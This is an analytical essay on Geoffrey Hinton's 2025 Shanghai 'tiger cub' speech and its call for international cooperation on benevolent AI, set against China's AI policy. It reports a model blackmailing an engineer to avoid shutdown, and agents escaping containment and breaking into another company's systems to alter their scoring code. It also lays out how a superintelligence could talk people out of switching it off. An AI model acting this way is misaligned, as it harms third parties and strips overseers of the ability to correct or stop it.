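# Geoffrey Hinton's "tiger cub" speech in Shanghai, July 2025, and his case for international cooperation on AI

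## The visit to Shanghai and the records of what Hinton said

On 26 July 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, on what appears to have been his first visit to China. He compared advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to a tiger cub, a charming pet that may kill its keeper once it has grown. He argued that every country has the same interest in preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people would hold lasting control over the world. He therefore proposed that governments competing over AI should share methods for making it benevolent, his word for AI that does not want to take control away from people. The proposal works only if governments share his fear of a takeover. It also requires the methods for making AI benevolent to be largely separate from those for making it more capable, since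 no government will readily help a rival build more capable systems.

Hinton, born in Britain in 1947, is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. His field is neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. The biography for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* lists him among the researchers who introduced backpropagation, the standard way to make those adjustments, and credits his Toronto group with breakthroughs that transformed speech and image recognition. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. From 2013 he also worked half-time for Google. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports that he left in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without being constrained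 by ties to a large company.

WAIC is a yearly event, part trade fair and part diplomatic occasion, which Shanghai hosts together with a high-level meeting on global AI governance. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) reported more than 800 companies at the eighth edition, in 2025, and more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions at its opening. Its political weight is recent. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a review of the conference by a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, Premier Li Qiang attended in 2024 and 2025, and nobody of his rank had attended before then. President Xi Jinping gave the opening address in July 2026, as Jiemian News' *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) records. Safety is a modest part of the programme. Concordia AI counted 16 forums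 on AI safety and governance among more than a hundred in 2025, compared with 15 the year before, though 2025 was the first year in which a headline session dealt explicitly with safety.

### The week of the visit

Hinton arrived on 22 July. According to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy that spoke to people familiar with his schedule, the trip was his first long-haul international journey in years and he was keen to fill the timetable. Less than two weeks earlier, an interviewer had asked him whether he would ever take his expertise to China to build a bridge, as his cousin Joan Hinton, a Manhattan Project physicist, had done after the war. He said no, because he was too old and did not speak the language, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

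The first four days of the visit were for a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western AI scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Beijing and Venice followed in 2024, and Shanghai was the fourth. The Safe AI Forum ran the Shanghai meeting with two local partners, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou Bowen directs. Hinton had signed the Beijing and Venice statements. According to the organisers' own history on the IDAIS website, he was among the scientists at work in Beijing in March 2024, which is consistent with a first visit to China in 2025 only if he took part from abroad.

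On the morning of 24 July, with the dialogue still under way, Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party Secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Yao also attended, as did Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that the guests praised the city's progress and expressed hope for stronger global cooperation. It attributes these views to the group as a whole, so it is not evidence of what Hinton himself told Chen. Journalists expected Hinton at the press conference that closed the IDAIS meeting the next evening, but he did not appear, and Yao and other scientists presented the joint statement.

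Hinton gave the speech on 26 July, the conference's opening day. At 5:10 that afternoon, by Geopolitechs' account, he arrived at a hotel in the Xuhui district straight from a closed-door meeting. There he held a public conversation with Zhou Bowen about, among other things, whether people can train an AI to be kind separately from training it to be clever. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) confirms that the conversation was part of the conference's Scientific Frontier Plenary Session.

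Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, during the conference. The official summary of this meeting does attribute remarks to him individually. He told Long that AI "must remain under human control" and is a promising area for global cooperation. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, because his public remarks that week dwelt on it. That is a reasonable guess, but neither summary mentions which risks came up. The officials' published replies are formulaic. Long said that China attaches great importance to both the development and the safety of AI, and Chen said that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety".

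### The Shanghai Consensus

The Shanghai Consensus, which the IDAIS scientists released on 25 July, warns of growing evidence that advanced future systems may deceive people and escape their control. It says some present systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Several case studies support the point. Hinton's favourite example that summer, which he had used in the interview with the question about China, was a language model that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to switch it off. Concordia AI notes that earlier IDAIS statements had placed such dangers largely in the future, and reads the new wording as a sign of greater urgency.

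The scientists asked for three things. First, developers of the most advanced models should give safety assurances. They should check each model internally and have outsiders assess it before release, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and monitor it afterwards. If a model crosses a critical threshold, such as being able to help a non-expert make a biochemical weapon, its developer should disclose the risk to the government. Second, countries should agree on red lines, things an AI system must never do, that others can verify, with an international body to bring national AI safety agencies together and standardise the tests. Third, scientists and companies should invest in systems that are safe by design, so that they no longer have to fix safety problems afterwards.

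The group had already proposed red lines in its Beijing statement of March 2024, which called for prohibiting systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their makers, or help build weapons of mass destruction. The Shanghai Consensus mostly added the evidence and the demand that compliance be checkable. It also asks for more than Hinton's speech does, because a verifiable red line requires governments to accept some sort of inspection, while a country can publish a training method without admitting inspectors.

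The organisers list 32 signatories. Hinton, Yao, Bengio and Russell head the list of scientists. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed, as did two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy and sets standards. The industry signatories were Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the Chinese start-up Stepfun. No signatory lists an affiliation with OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and none is a serving government minister. Zhou Bowen attended but is not listed as a signatory, though two research scientists from his laboratory are.

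A fifth meeting, in London in 2026, shifted the focus from deception to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that participants warned that non-state actors with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and called on states to coordinate against that and against biological misuse. Hinton had told his Shanghai audience that cooperation would be hard in some fields, including cyberattacks.

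### How far to trust the texts of the speech

The full texts of the speech in circulation are edited transcripts, and some of them were translated from Hinton's English into Chinese and back. The resulting errors are easiest to see in the technical first half, because he had given that half many times before and earlier summaries survive. In Geopolitechs' version, he says that the older, rule-based tradition in AI "focuses on numbers", and that psychologists think numbers get their meaning from sets of features. The same passage in the Bristol abstract is about words, which is the only reading that makes sense. Geopolitechs also describes copies of a neural network pooling their knowledge by averaging "bits", whereas in the Bristol abstract they average their weights, the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. Geopolitechs' text also says that software that can run on any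 machine uses little power, one paragraph after explaining that such software needs a lot. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), the abstract of a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), correctly states that digital computers consume a lot of energy and that, in exchange, the identical model can run on different hardware.

These slips don't affect the argument about cooperation, but others come closer to doing so. The version from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark turns the tiger into a lion and reverses a comparison with a three-year-old child. Hinton used that comparison to explain why people could not simply switch off a more intelligent system, which would talk its operators out of pulling the plug. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, quote him as saying that "we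 would be like three-year-olds" and the machines like adults. Geopolitechs gives the comparison the same way round, and only that version fits his point. The two reports differ slightly over the tiger, but not in a way that affects his argument. In Jin and Qian, the keeper of a tiger must either train it or get rid of it, and Hinton then says that getting rid of AI is impossible; Geopolitechs applies the choice to AI directly.

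Geopolitechs' transcript of the conversation with Zhou contains at least one error that reverses Hinton's meaning. When Hinton corrects Zhou's summary of his idea, the transcript reads "you'll have an AI that's both smart and not benevolent". He must have said, or meant, "smart and benevolent", because the next sentences describe two sets of techniques, one for each quality, applied to the same AI.

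Geopolitechs' full text drops a qualification, which is a more serious problem because it is harder to spot. China Daily quotes Hinton directly as saying that the techniques for training a benevolent AI "may be moderately independent" of the techniques for making AI smarter. In Geopolitechs' text, making AI benevolent is "a different challenge from making AI smarter". A reader who had only that text would think Hinton was surer than he was that the two can be separated. China Daily's sentence reads as if it was written in English, perhaps for one of the slides that circulated with the speech, so it is the better authority on this point.

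The records also differ on how confident Hinton was that countries would share what they found. In Geopolitechs' text, he says a country that discovered how to prevent a takeover "would likely share it". In a separate interview with Jin and Qian, who write for the Shanghai business news service Yicai, he said countries "would be very happy to share it". The difference may not come from translation, as he may have put it more strongly in conversation.

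### What was new in Shanghai

Hinton had already used the speech's title, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", in Toronto in October 2023, at MIT the following month and in Bristol on 2 June 2025. The Bristol abstract covers much of the Shanghai lecture's science: a tiny language model he built in 1985, the claim that today's chatbots descend from it and understand language much as people do, and the advantage digital systems have in sharing what they learn. A comparison of words to Lego bricks takes up a good part of the Shanghai text and also appears in a listener's notes of a Toronto talk on 25 June 2025 (justunsix, 2025, in *Frontiers of AI*).

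Hinton used the tiger cub comparison at least as early as April 2025. In a CBS television interview that month, which Nolan reports, he said that people are like the owner of a "really cute tiger cub" and should worry unless they can be very sure it will not want to kill them when grown. He said the public should press governments to regulate, while the large companies were lobbying for less regulation. Nolan reports no proposal for countries to work together. The Bristol abstract, which ends with a warning against developing such systems for short-term profit, doesn't contain one either, though an abstract is weak evidence of what a speaker left out of a talk.

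By 9 July Hinton had combined the image and the proposal. Speaking by video link to the AI for Good summit, a United Nations event in Geneva, he described a tiger cub "that can already blackmail you" and suggested that the United States and China collaborate on training AI systems to be less likely to want to take over. He said this would be the "thin end of a wedge" in a relationship otherwise governed by each side's fear of losing an arms race. Asked what researchers should work on, he called for an international effort to set up institutes to study how to make AI benevolent. He wanted the most powerful systems in particular to be benevolent so that they could restrain malevolent ones trained by bad actors, which people would not be able to do. Geopolitechs' text of the Shanghai speech does not include that last idea.

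The general call for cooperation is older still. The Venice statement, which Hinton signed in September 2024, described AI safety as a "global public good" and suggested that states set it apart as an area for joint academic and technical work. The Shanghai speech added a mechanism and a reason to think that rivals could accept it. Each country would do its own research at home, and a community of national AI safety agencies would share the results. Because the techniques for making AI benevolent might be moderately independent of those for making it intelligent, no country would have to give away a competitive advantage. Digital Watch's transcript of the Geneva session does not contain this argument about independence. The audience was also different, since Hinton was now making the case in person in China, at a conference that the Chinese premier had opened the same day.

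## Hinton's case: a shared danger and a shared interest

Hinton spent about half of the Shanghai speech on how language models work before he turned to the danger. Someone who thinks a chatbot merely strings likely words together has little reason to fear its successors, so he first argued that language models understand language in much the way people do.

### Understanding and sharing

Hinton starts with two theories of meaning. In the older, logical tradition of AI, words are symbols and a system reasons by applying rules to them. Psychologists held that the meaning of a word is a large set of features, so that "cat" is something like animate, furry and domestic. The small model that Hinton built in 1985 combined the two ideas by giving each word a set of features and using the features of earlier words to predict the next one. It stored no sentences, but could generate them from the interactions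 between features, which held all its information about how words relate. In Geopolitechs' text, Hinton calls today's large models descendants of this one, with more words as input, more layers of neurons and more complicated interactions.

He then used Lego to explain what it means to understand a sentence. Each word is like a brick with perhaps thousands of dimensions, and it changes shape to fit the words around it. It also has many "arms" that "shake hands" with other words, and its shape affects which hands it can shake. "Bank", for instance, would take one shape beside "river" and another beside "loan". Understanding a sentence means finding shapes that let all the words lock together, and Hinton compared the result to the way a string of amino acids forms a protein. He thinks people and language models both understand sentences this way, so he sees no further, "real" understanding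 that only people have.

Many researchers dispute this. Even Kalvapalle's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (2025), published by Hinton's own university's news service, counted a claim about language models among his most "controversial contentions". But the rest of his case doesn't depend on this claim, because an agent that plans and persuades well enough is dangerous whether or not philosophers agree that it understands anything.

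The same goes for his bolder claim, made to Zhou Bowen later that day, that chatbots able to handle images as well as text are already conscious. He defended it with a puzzle about many metal rods thrown into the air and frozen as they tumble. Most people expect about as many rods to be nearly vertical as nearly horizontal. In fact, about 114 times as many lie within one degree of horizontal as within one degree of vertical, because there are many horizontal directions and only one vertical one. Hinton said people can use a word correctly all their lives and still have a false theory of it, and he thinks "subjective experience" is such a term. The puzzle is a good reason to distrust the intuition that machines cannot be conscious, but it is not evidence that they are, and the case for cooperation doesn't depend on whether they are.

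Hinton had been comparing digital and biological intelligence since at least July 2023, when he gave the conference talk *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023). A brain runs on about 30 watts, but every brain has its own wiring. One person's connection strengths are therefore useless to anybody else, so people have to pass on what they know in words. Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people can transfer about 100 bits a second, even if the listener understands everything. Digital computers use far more power to make every copy of a program behave identically, which lets the copies exchange their weights directly.

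Hinton gave no worked example, but the arithmetic is simple. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, holds 16 trillion bits. Sending them at 100 bits a second would take 160 billion seconds, or about 5,000 years. A data-centre link that carries 100 billion bits a second would send them in under three minutes. Copies of a model can also combine what they learn. A developer can run a thousand copies on different material, calculate how each copy's weights should change, and apply the average change to all of them, so that every copy learns something from all the material.

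However, the figure of 5,000 years exaggerates the gap because it is based on raw bits rather than useful knowledge. Many of a model's bits are redundant, and engineers often cut weights from 16 bits to 4 with little loss. A short sentence can also teach a lot to a listener who already knows most of the subject. The limit of 100 bits a second also doesn't apply to distillation between machines, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Hinton explained why in an October 2026 podcast, according to 虎嗅网's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation. A large model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a small model that learns all these probabilities learns far more than one that sees only the final answer.

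Averaging also works only between copies of the same network, so an American model and a Chinese one could not pool their learning this way. Hinton's point still holds with these corrections, because a system that learns in a thousand places at once could overtake people even if it learned no more from each experience than they do.

### Why an agent would seek control

The danger comes from AI agents, systems that take actions over many steps to reach a goal, rather than from intelligence by itself. According to Jin and Qian, Hinton told the conference that such agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them, and that they will seek more control to do so. For example, an agent told to keep a company's website running will do it more reliably if it has more passwords, a bigger budget and nobody able to switch it off. Much the same is true of almost any goal, which is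 why Hinton expects agents to adopt survival and control as sub-goals, intermediate aims that help with the task, even if nobody programs them in.

This reasoning shows that control is useful for most goals, but not that every agent will pursue it, since a developer might train an agent to stop and ask before it takes on any new power. Whether agents do pursue control has to be observed, and Hinton had much less evidence in July 2025 than he had a year later. In 2025 his main example was the model that tried to blackmail an engineer. By November 2026 he was citing agents that had escaped their restrictions, learned to communicate with one another and colluded to cheat. They tried to break into another company's systems to find and alter the code that scored their work, so that they would get the reward without doing the task properly. This description comes from 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多*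 (2026), a Chinese translation of his interview on the American television programme *Firing Line*.

He seems to have had in mind an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents carried it out, though no human had told them to. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their models had also broken into outside organisations, in Google's case during a test of hacking ability.

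By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and provide little evidence of any risk to human existence, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). He is right that better-built test environments would have stopped some of them. But weak containment explains only how the agents got out. By Hinton's account, they then went after the scoring code, seeking access to somebody else's computers as a means to a reward. Hinton had predicted sub-goals of this kind. Still, the aim was narrow and the control temporary, and nothing in these reports shows an agent trying to hold power permanently.

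Hinton argued in Shanghai that an off switch would not protect people from AI agents that sought control, because a system smarter than its operators would talk them out of using it, as an adult manages a three-year-old. He gave a fuller version of the argument on *Firing Line*. The switch would be held by a person, since nobody would want an AI to hold it. He said current systems are already about as persuasive as people, and a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people, would be much more persuasive. It would only have to talk to the person holding the switch, and would not need a robot body or a stolen password.

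A developer could try to prevent the conversation by hiding the system's output from the person at the switch, or by making the switch work automatically when a monitor detects trouble. These measures would make persuasion harder, and Hinton doesn't show that they must fail. But they would also make the AI less useful, because an AI is useful only if people act on what it tells them, and anyone who does so can be persuaded. Hinton also pointed out in the October podcast that a model stored as a file does nothing. The risk begins when a company runs the model to find out whether it is safe.

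### What the tiger cub adds

Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub, whose keeper must either train it never to attack or get rid of it. He ruled out getting rid of AI because it was too valuable in healthcare, education, work on climate change and the search for new materials, and because if one country gave it up, others would not.

The tiger cub illustrates Hinton's argument well but is very weak evidence for it. A cub's good behaviour doesn't predict how the grown animal will behave, and its keeper has the most power over it at the start. Similarly, a government that waits until AI is dangerous before it funds research on benevolence will have waited too long. But people know that grown tigers kill because they have seen grown tigers, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. Its dispositions will come from training, while a tiger's come from a long line of hunters, so it may be easier to shape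 than a tiger, or much stranger. The reasons to expect danger are the argument about sub-goals and the behaviour of actual AI agents, and the tiger comparison gives no further reason to anyone who finds those unconvincing.

The tiger comparison also leaves out the option of a cage. Zoos keep tigers quite safely because a tiger is stronger than its keeper but not smarter. Hinton's two options make sense only if caging an AI would fail, so that part of his argument depends on the claim about persuasion.

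He also left out the option of keeping the AI that exists and not building anything far more intelligent than people. AI's usefulness doesn't rule this out. When Zhou asked him about AI in science, Hinton's best example was predicting how proteins fold, which was done by a specialised program. Only his second reason, that other countries would carry on, counts against this option, and it is a political forecast. Hinton has since signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, one of the earlier open letters that Nichols (2026) mentions in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

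Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a few decades. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, attacked that figure on a *New York Times* podcast in September 2026. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling it "not grounded on science" and adding, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview on 13 October that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

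Huang has a point about Hinton's record of predictions. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outdo them within five years, and hospitals still need radiologists. He has also erred in the other direction, since he once expected superintelligence to take another 10 or 20 years and now thinks it could arrive within the next few. The bus comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a 10 percent risk is too small to worry about, but it is weaker against the charge that the number has no basis, because the odds of a bus crash come from crash records and there are no records of AI takeovers. Hinton's case would lose very little if he dropped the number and said only that nobody can show the risk to be negligible.

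The bus comparison also fits poorly with the tiger comparison. A passenger can choose not to board, but Hinton told his Shanghai audience that humanity has no such choice. The comparison better supports inspecting the bus before it leaves, which is close to what he was proposing by then. Huang is nearer to that position than the quarrel suggests. In the same podcast, he said that AI labs that lack control of their systems should not release them.

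### The shared interest

If people have to train AI to be harmless, and every country with advanced AI has to succeed at it, the problem becomes political. Hinton conceded to the conference that countries would find it hard to cooperate on cyberattacks, lethal weapons and disinformation because their interests differ. Governments use all of these against each other, so a better defence for one is a loss for another. But every government would lose in an AI takeover. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he told Jin and Qian, and he expected any country that found a way to prevent a takeover to share it gladly.

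Cooperation of this kind requires no goodwill. If one government discovered how to train an AI that doesn't want control and kept the method secret, its own systems would be safe but its rival's would not, and the border would not stop an AI that escaped the rival's control. The first government would therefore be safer if the rival used the method too, whereas with an ordinary military secret it would gain from the rival's not having it.

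The reasoning holds only for a government that fears a rival's runaway AI more than a rival's obedient one. A government with the opposite fear would hesitate to share a method for keeping AI under control, because the method would also remove the rival's best reason to slow down. Hinton's term "benevolent" avoids part of this difficulty, because an AI that cared about people in general would make a poor weapon. But a government might prefer an AI that cared about its own citizens first, and Hinton did not discuss in his speech how governments could agree on whom a benevolent AI should serve.

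Countries could act on this shared interest through the network of national AI safety institutes that Hinton proposed. An institute could test a training method on its own country's best models and publish the method without the models. Other institutes could then check whether the method works by trying it on their own countries' models. They would soon discover a false claim if such methods work on more than one kind of model. Hinton left open the technical questions of whether they do and whether countries can share them without revealing how to make models more capable.

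The institutes would also need access to the most advanced models, and governments can withhold it even from allies. Reuters reports that the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access for safety tests and lifted the block only in October 2026.

Besides a common interest, Hinton claimed a global consensus that people should stay in control of the world, according to Geopolitechs' text. Less than seven weeks later, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, told another Shanghai conference that fear of AI is exaggerated and "stoked by certain organizations and people that ...". The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) also lists the principles on which he thinks realistic forecasts should rest: there will be no global consensus, AI will surpass human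 intelligence, and power will flow naturally to the most intelligent agents. He said people should embrace this "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure".

Sutton therefore accepts most of Hinton's forecast but rejects his attitude to it. This objection is harder to answer than disbelief, because more evidence about what agents can do will not settle it. Sutton's account of intelligence even fits Hinton's worry. In the Shanghai government's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), he judges an agent's intelligence by how well it can predict and control the signals it receives, above all its reward. Agents that broke into a computer to change their own scores would be controlling their reward. Sutton proposes "decentralized cooperation" in place of a common purpose. Hinton's network is fairly decentralised, since each country would run its own research, but it has no point unless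 its members share the purpose of keeping people in charge.

Hinton has answered the charge that people who fear AI are serving somebody's interests by making the same charge against those who dismiss the danger. He said on *Firing Line* that experts have left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to warn the public, while those who say there is nothing to worry about tend to own AI companies. That is a reasonable guide to whom to distrust, but it did not answer the question he had been asked, which was about the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She accepts that AI carries urgent risks, but thinks that talk of extinction is overblown and distracts from them. Most governments are probably closer to Li's view than to Sutton's, and a government closer to Li's would not object to Hinton's network but would have little desire to fund it.

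### From shared research to containment

By autumn 2026 Hinton was asking for more than shared research. He addressed a briefing for US senators led by Bernie Sanders, which KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) dates to 16 September. There he encountered the idea that AI companies should have to prove a product safe before they release it, as drug companies do, and he took it up in the podcast of 6 October. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a short Chinese report, has him explaining that a drug company must first convince the US Food and Drug Administration, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and that AI needs at least as much scrutiny. This would move the burden of proof from the public to the developer. He still did not think that AI could be stopped, and said that regulation should be less like a car's brakes and more like its steering wheel.

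A week later he, Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries published an open letter prompted by the summer's break-ins. They called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of security incidents. Nichols reports that they wanted companies to report every containment failure to this body, and wanted the reports eventually made public. In the short term they recommended "airgapping" such models, which means disconnecting them from the internet. The Canadian Press quotes their warning that without immediate changes, "future incidents will be far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure". They also thought voluntary commitments were inadequate. Only weeks earlier, six large American companies had signed a White House accord consisting of such commitments.

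In Shanghai, Hinton had named cyberattacks as a field where countries would struggle to cooperate, but here he was asking for an international body to deal with AI models that can hack. The two positions are partly compatible. In Shanghai he was talking about attacks that governments order, while the letter was about models that break out without orders, which no government wants. But a register of failures would also show which systems each country's models can break into, and governments may be unwilling to publish that. A research institute that shares a training method reveals much less.

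Hinton also expects containment to fail eventually. He said on *Firing Line* that people will not be able to keep control of systems much more intelligent than themselves, because such systems will find a way around any restraint. He sees the task as making them beings with which people would be willing to share the planet, and offered a mother's care for her baby as the model. He told the *Guardian* that "we only have a couple of years to adapt". In November he repeated to Kennedy, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026), that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that far too little effort was going into working out how to live alongside it. He was also unconvinced by companies that say they must press on in case China gets there first.

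## China's development-first position and how far it shares Hinton's fear

On the morning of Hinton's speech, Premier Li Qiang set out the Chinese government's aims for AI at the same conference, and hardly any of them concerned a takeover. In the official summary, which Geopolitechs reproduces in English, Li acknowledged that AI's risks had drawn wide attention and said that people should control the technology however it develops. Most of the summary is about spreading AI. Li suggested that countries share existing AI, above all with the Global South, develop new technology together with more open-source work, and agree on common rules that balance development and safety. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai.

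In this development-first position, the main aim is AI's growth and wide use, and safety is a condition they must meet rather than a reason to hold back.

### The case for putting access first

A health ministry in a country with few doctors and no data centres has little reason to worry first about superintelligence. AI could help read its X-rays now, and each year without it leaves the country further behind those that have it. If a few foreign companies own the best systems, they set the price, and their governments can cut off the supply. The country will also have little say over safety, because it lacks the means to run the models and test them. If the leading powers agreed to hold AI back, such a country might well suspect them of protecting their lead.

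Chinese ministers made this case at a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations during the conference. According to Concordia AI, the science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and unequal access among the main challenges of AI, and a vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, stressed inclusive development. Andrew Yao, who had just signed the Shanghai Consensus, also spoke about the digital divide, so the same person can fear an AI takeover and worry about unequal access.

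Yan Junjie, founder of the Shanghai company MiniMax, gave the industry's version in a speech about AI for everyone. He argued that no single company would monopolise the technology. That would help the health ministry but make Hinton's problem harder, because each additional developer of powerful AI would also have to succeed in making it benevolent.

Li called AI a global public good, the phrase the Venice statement had used for AI safety. Economists use the term for things that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that are hard to keep anyone from using. A published safety method fits that description quite well, but AI itself doesn't, because it runs on scarce chips and its owner can refuse to serve a customer. China's best answer to this objection is the open-weight model, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. But a developer cannot recall such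 a model after releasing it, and a user could retrain it to remove whatever benevolence the developer had put in.

The conference also released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The first nine points are mostly about building AI and getting people to use it, and cover industry, data centres, open-source communities, data, energy and public services. The tenth, on safety governance, includes risk assessments, testing, emergency responses, sharing information about threats, and more research on safety and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The plan calls in general terms for AI to be controllable, but doesn't describe an AI that escapes control.

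The order of the plan's provisions proves little about its priorities, and Concordia AI read the safety provisions as strong support for international measures. It was less sure that anyone would carry them out. The plan was issued under the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and it named no body to implement it.

### What each side meant by cooperation

Three days before the conference, on 23 July, the White House had published its own AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Both plans call for faster innovation, more infrastructure and open-source development, but they differ over who should lead. The American plan aimed for American dominance and the adoption of American technology by allies, while the Chinese plan made the United Nations the main channel for governance and promised help to developing countries.

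China's offer is also a way to compete. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di discusses the Shanghai plan alongside the American one under a subtitle taken from Mao Zedong, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside". Mao's revolutionaries won the villages first and the cities afterwards. The modern equivalent would be to win customers in the developing world while the United States concentrates on its richer allies. A country that adopts Chinese models will probably depend on Chinese updates and engineers, much as it would have depended on American ones. It may still be better off with two suppliers to choose from.

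Hinton and his hosts both called for cooperation, but on different things. Li wanted countries to spread AI and write common rules, with help going mainly from countries that have AI to countries that lack it. China and the United States could do all of this without learning anything about how to prevent an AI takeover. Hinton wanted research on how to stop AI from wanting control. The countries building the most capable systems matter most for that research, and China and the United States could do much of it by themselves.

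Still, the two proposals overlap. The Chinese plan called for countries to share platforms for safety testing, recognise each other's test results and exchange good practice. These would be useful parts of the network of safety institutes that Hinton wanted. The American plan framed AI as a race, but it also called for investment in research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems. So in the same week, both governments endorsed some of the research that Hinton wanted them to share, though neither offered to do it with the other.

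### Warnings from inside the Chinese system

Some advisers to China's leaders came much closer to Hinton's view than Li did. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. He said at the conference that AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself. He argued that once it runs its own training, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also said that countries and companies that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight. Concordia AI noted that he had not spoken publicly about such dangers before. But the warning took up one slide of his talk, and nobody outside the Politburo knows whether he had given it there.

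Concordia AI recorded several other signals. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, confirmed that the government had backed the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Five more companies signed voluntary safety commitments, bringing the total to 22. The new version of the commitments added a promise to take part in international exchanges on safety but dropped earlier references to AI agents, the systems that worry Hinton most.

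The best evidence that Chinese officials had thought about an AI takeover predates Hinton's visit. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversaw the release of an AI safety framework. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the framework did not rule out that future AI would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Apart from self-awareness, which Hinton's argument doesn't need, these are roughly the sub-goals he expects agents to adopt.

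In September 2025 the regulator added a sudden leap in intelligence to the start of the scenario. It also adopted the prevention of loss of control as a principle, which an expert commentary on its website said was meant to guard against threats to human survival. In May 2026 it and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers must become better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also mention "operational loss of control", a more ordinary danger. For example, an agent might delete the wrong files without any aim of taking power from humans.

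### What Xi Jinping meant by losing control

A speech by the country's leader has much more authority than a regulator's framework. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened that year's conference and said that, because AI is advancing so quickly, people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws, technical monitoring and early warning systems to keep AI under human control. The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international agreement on AI.

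MIRI's memo includes earlier statements of the same kind. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to stop it at critical moments. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. These statements show that Chinese officials had talked about uncontrollable AI well before they could cite American rivals' accidents, though a memo that collects promising signals naturally leaves out the unpromising ones.

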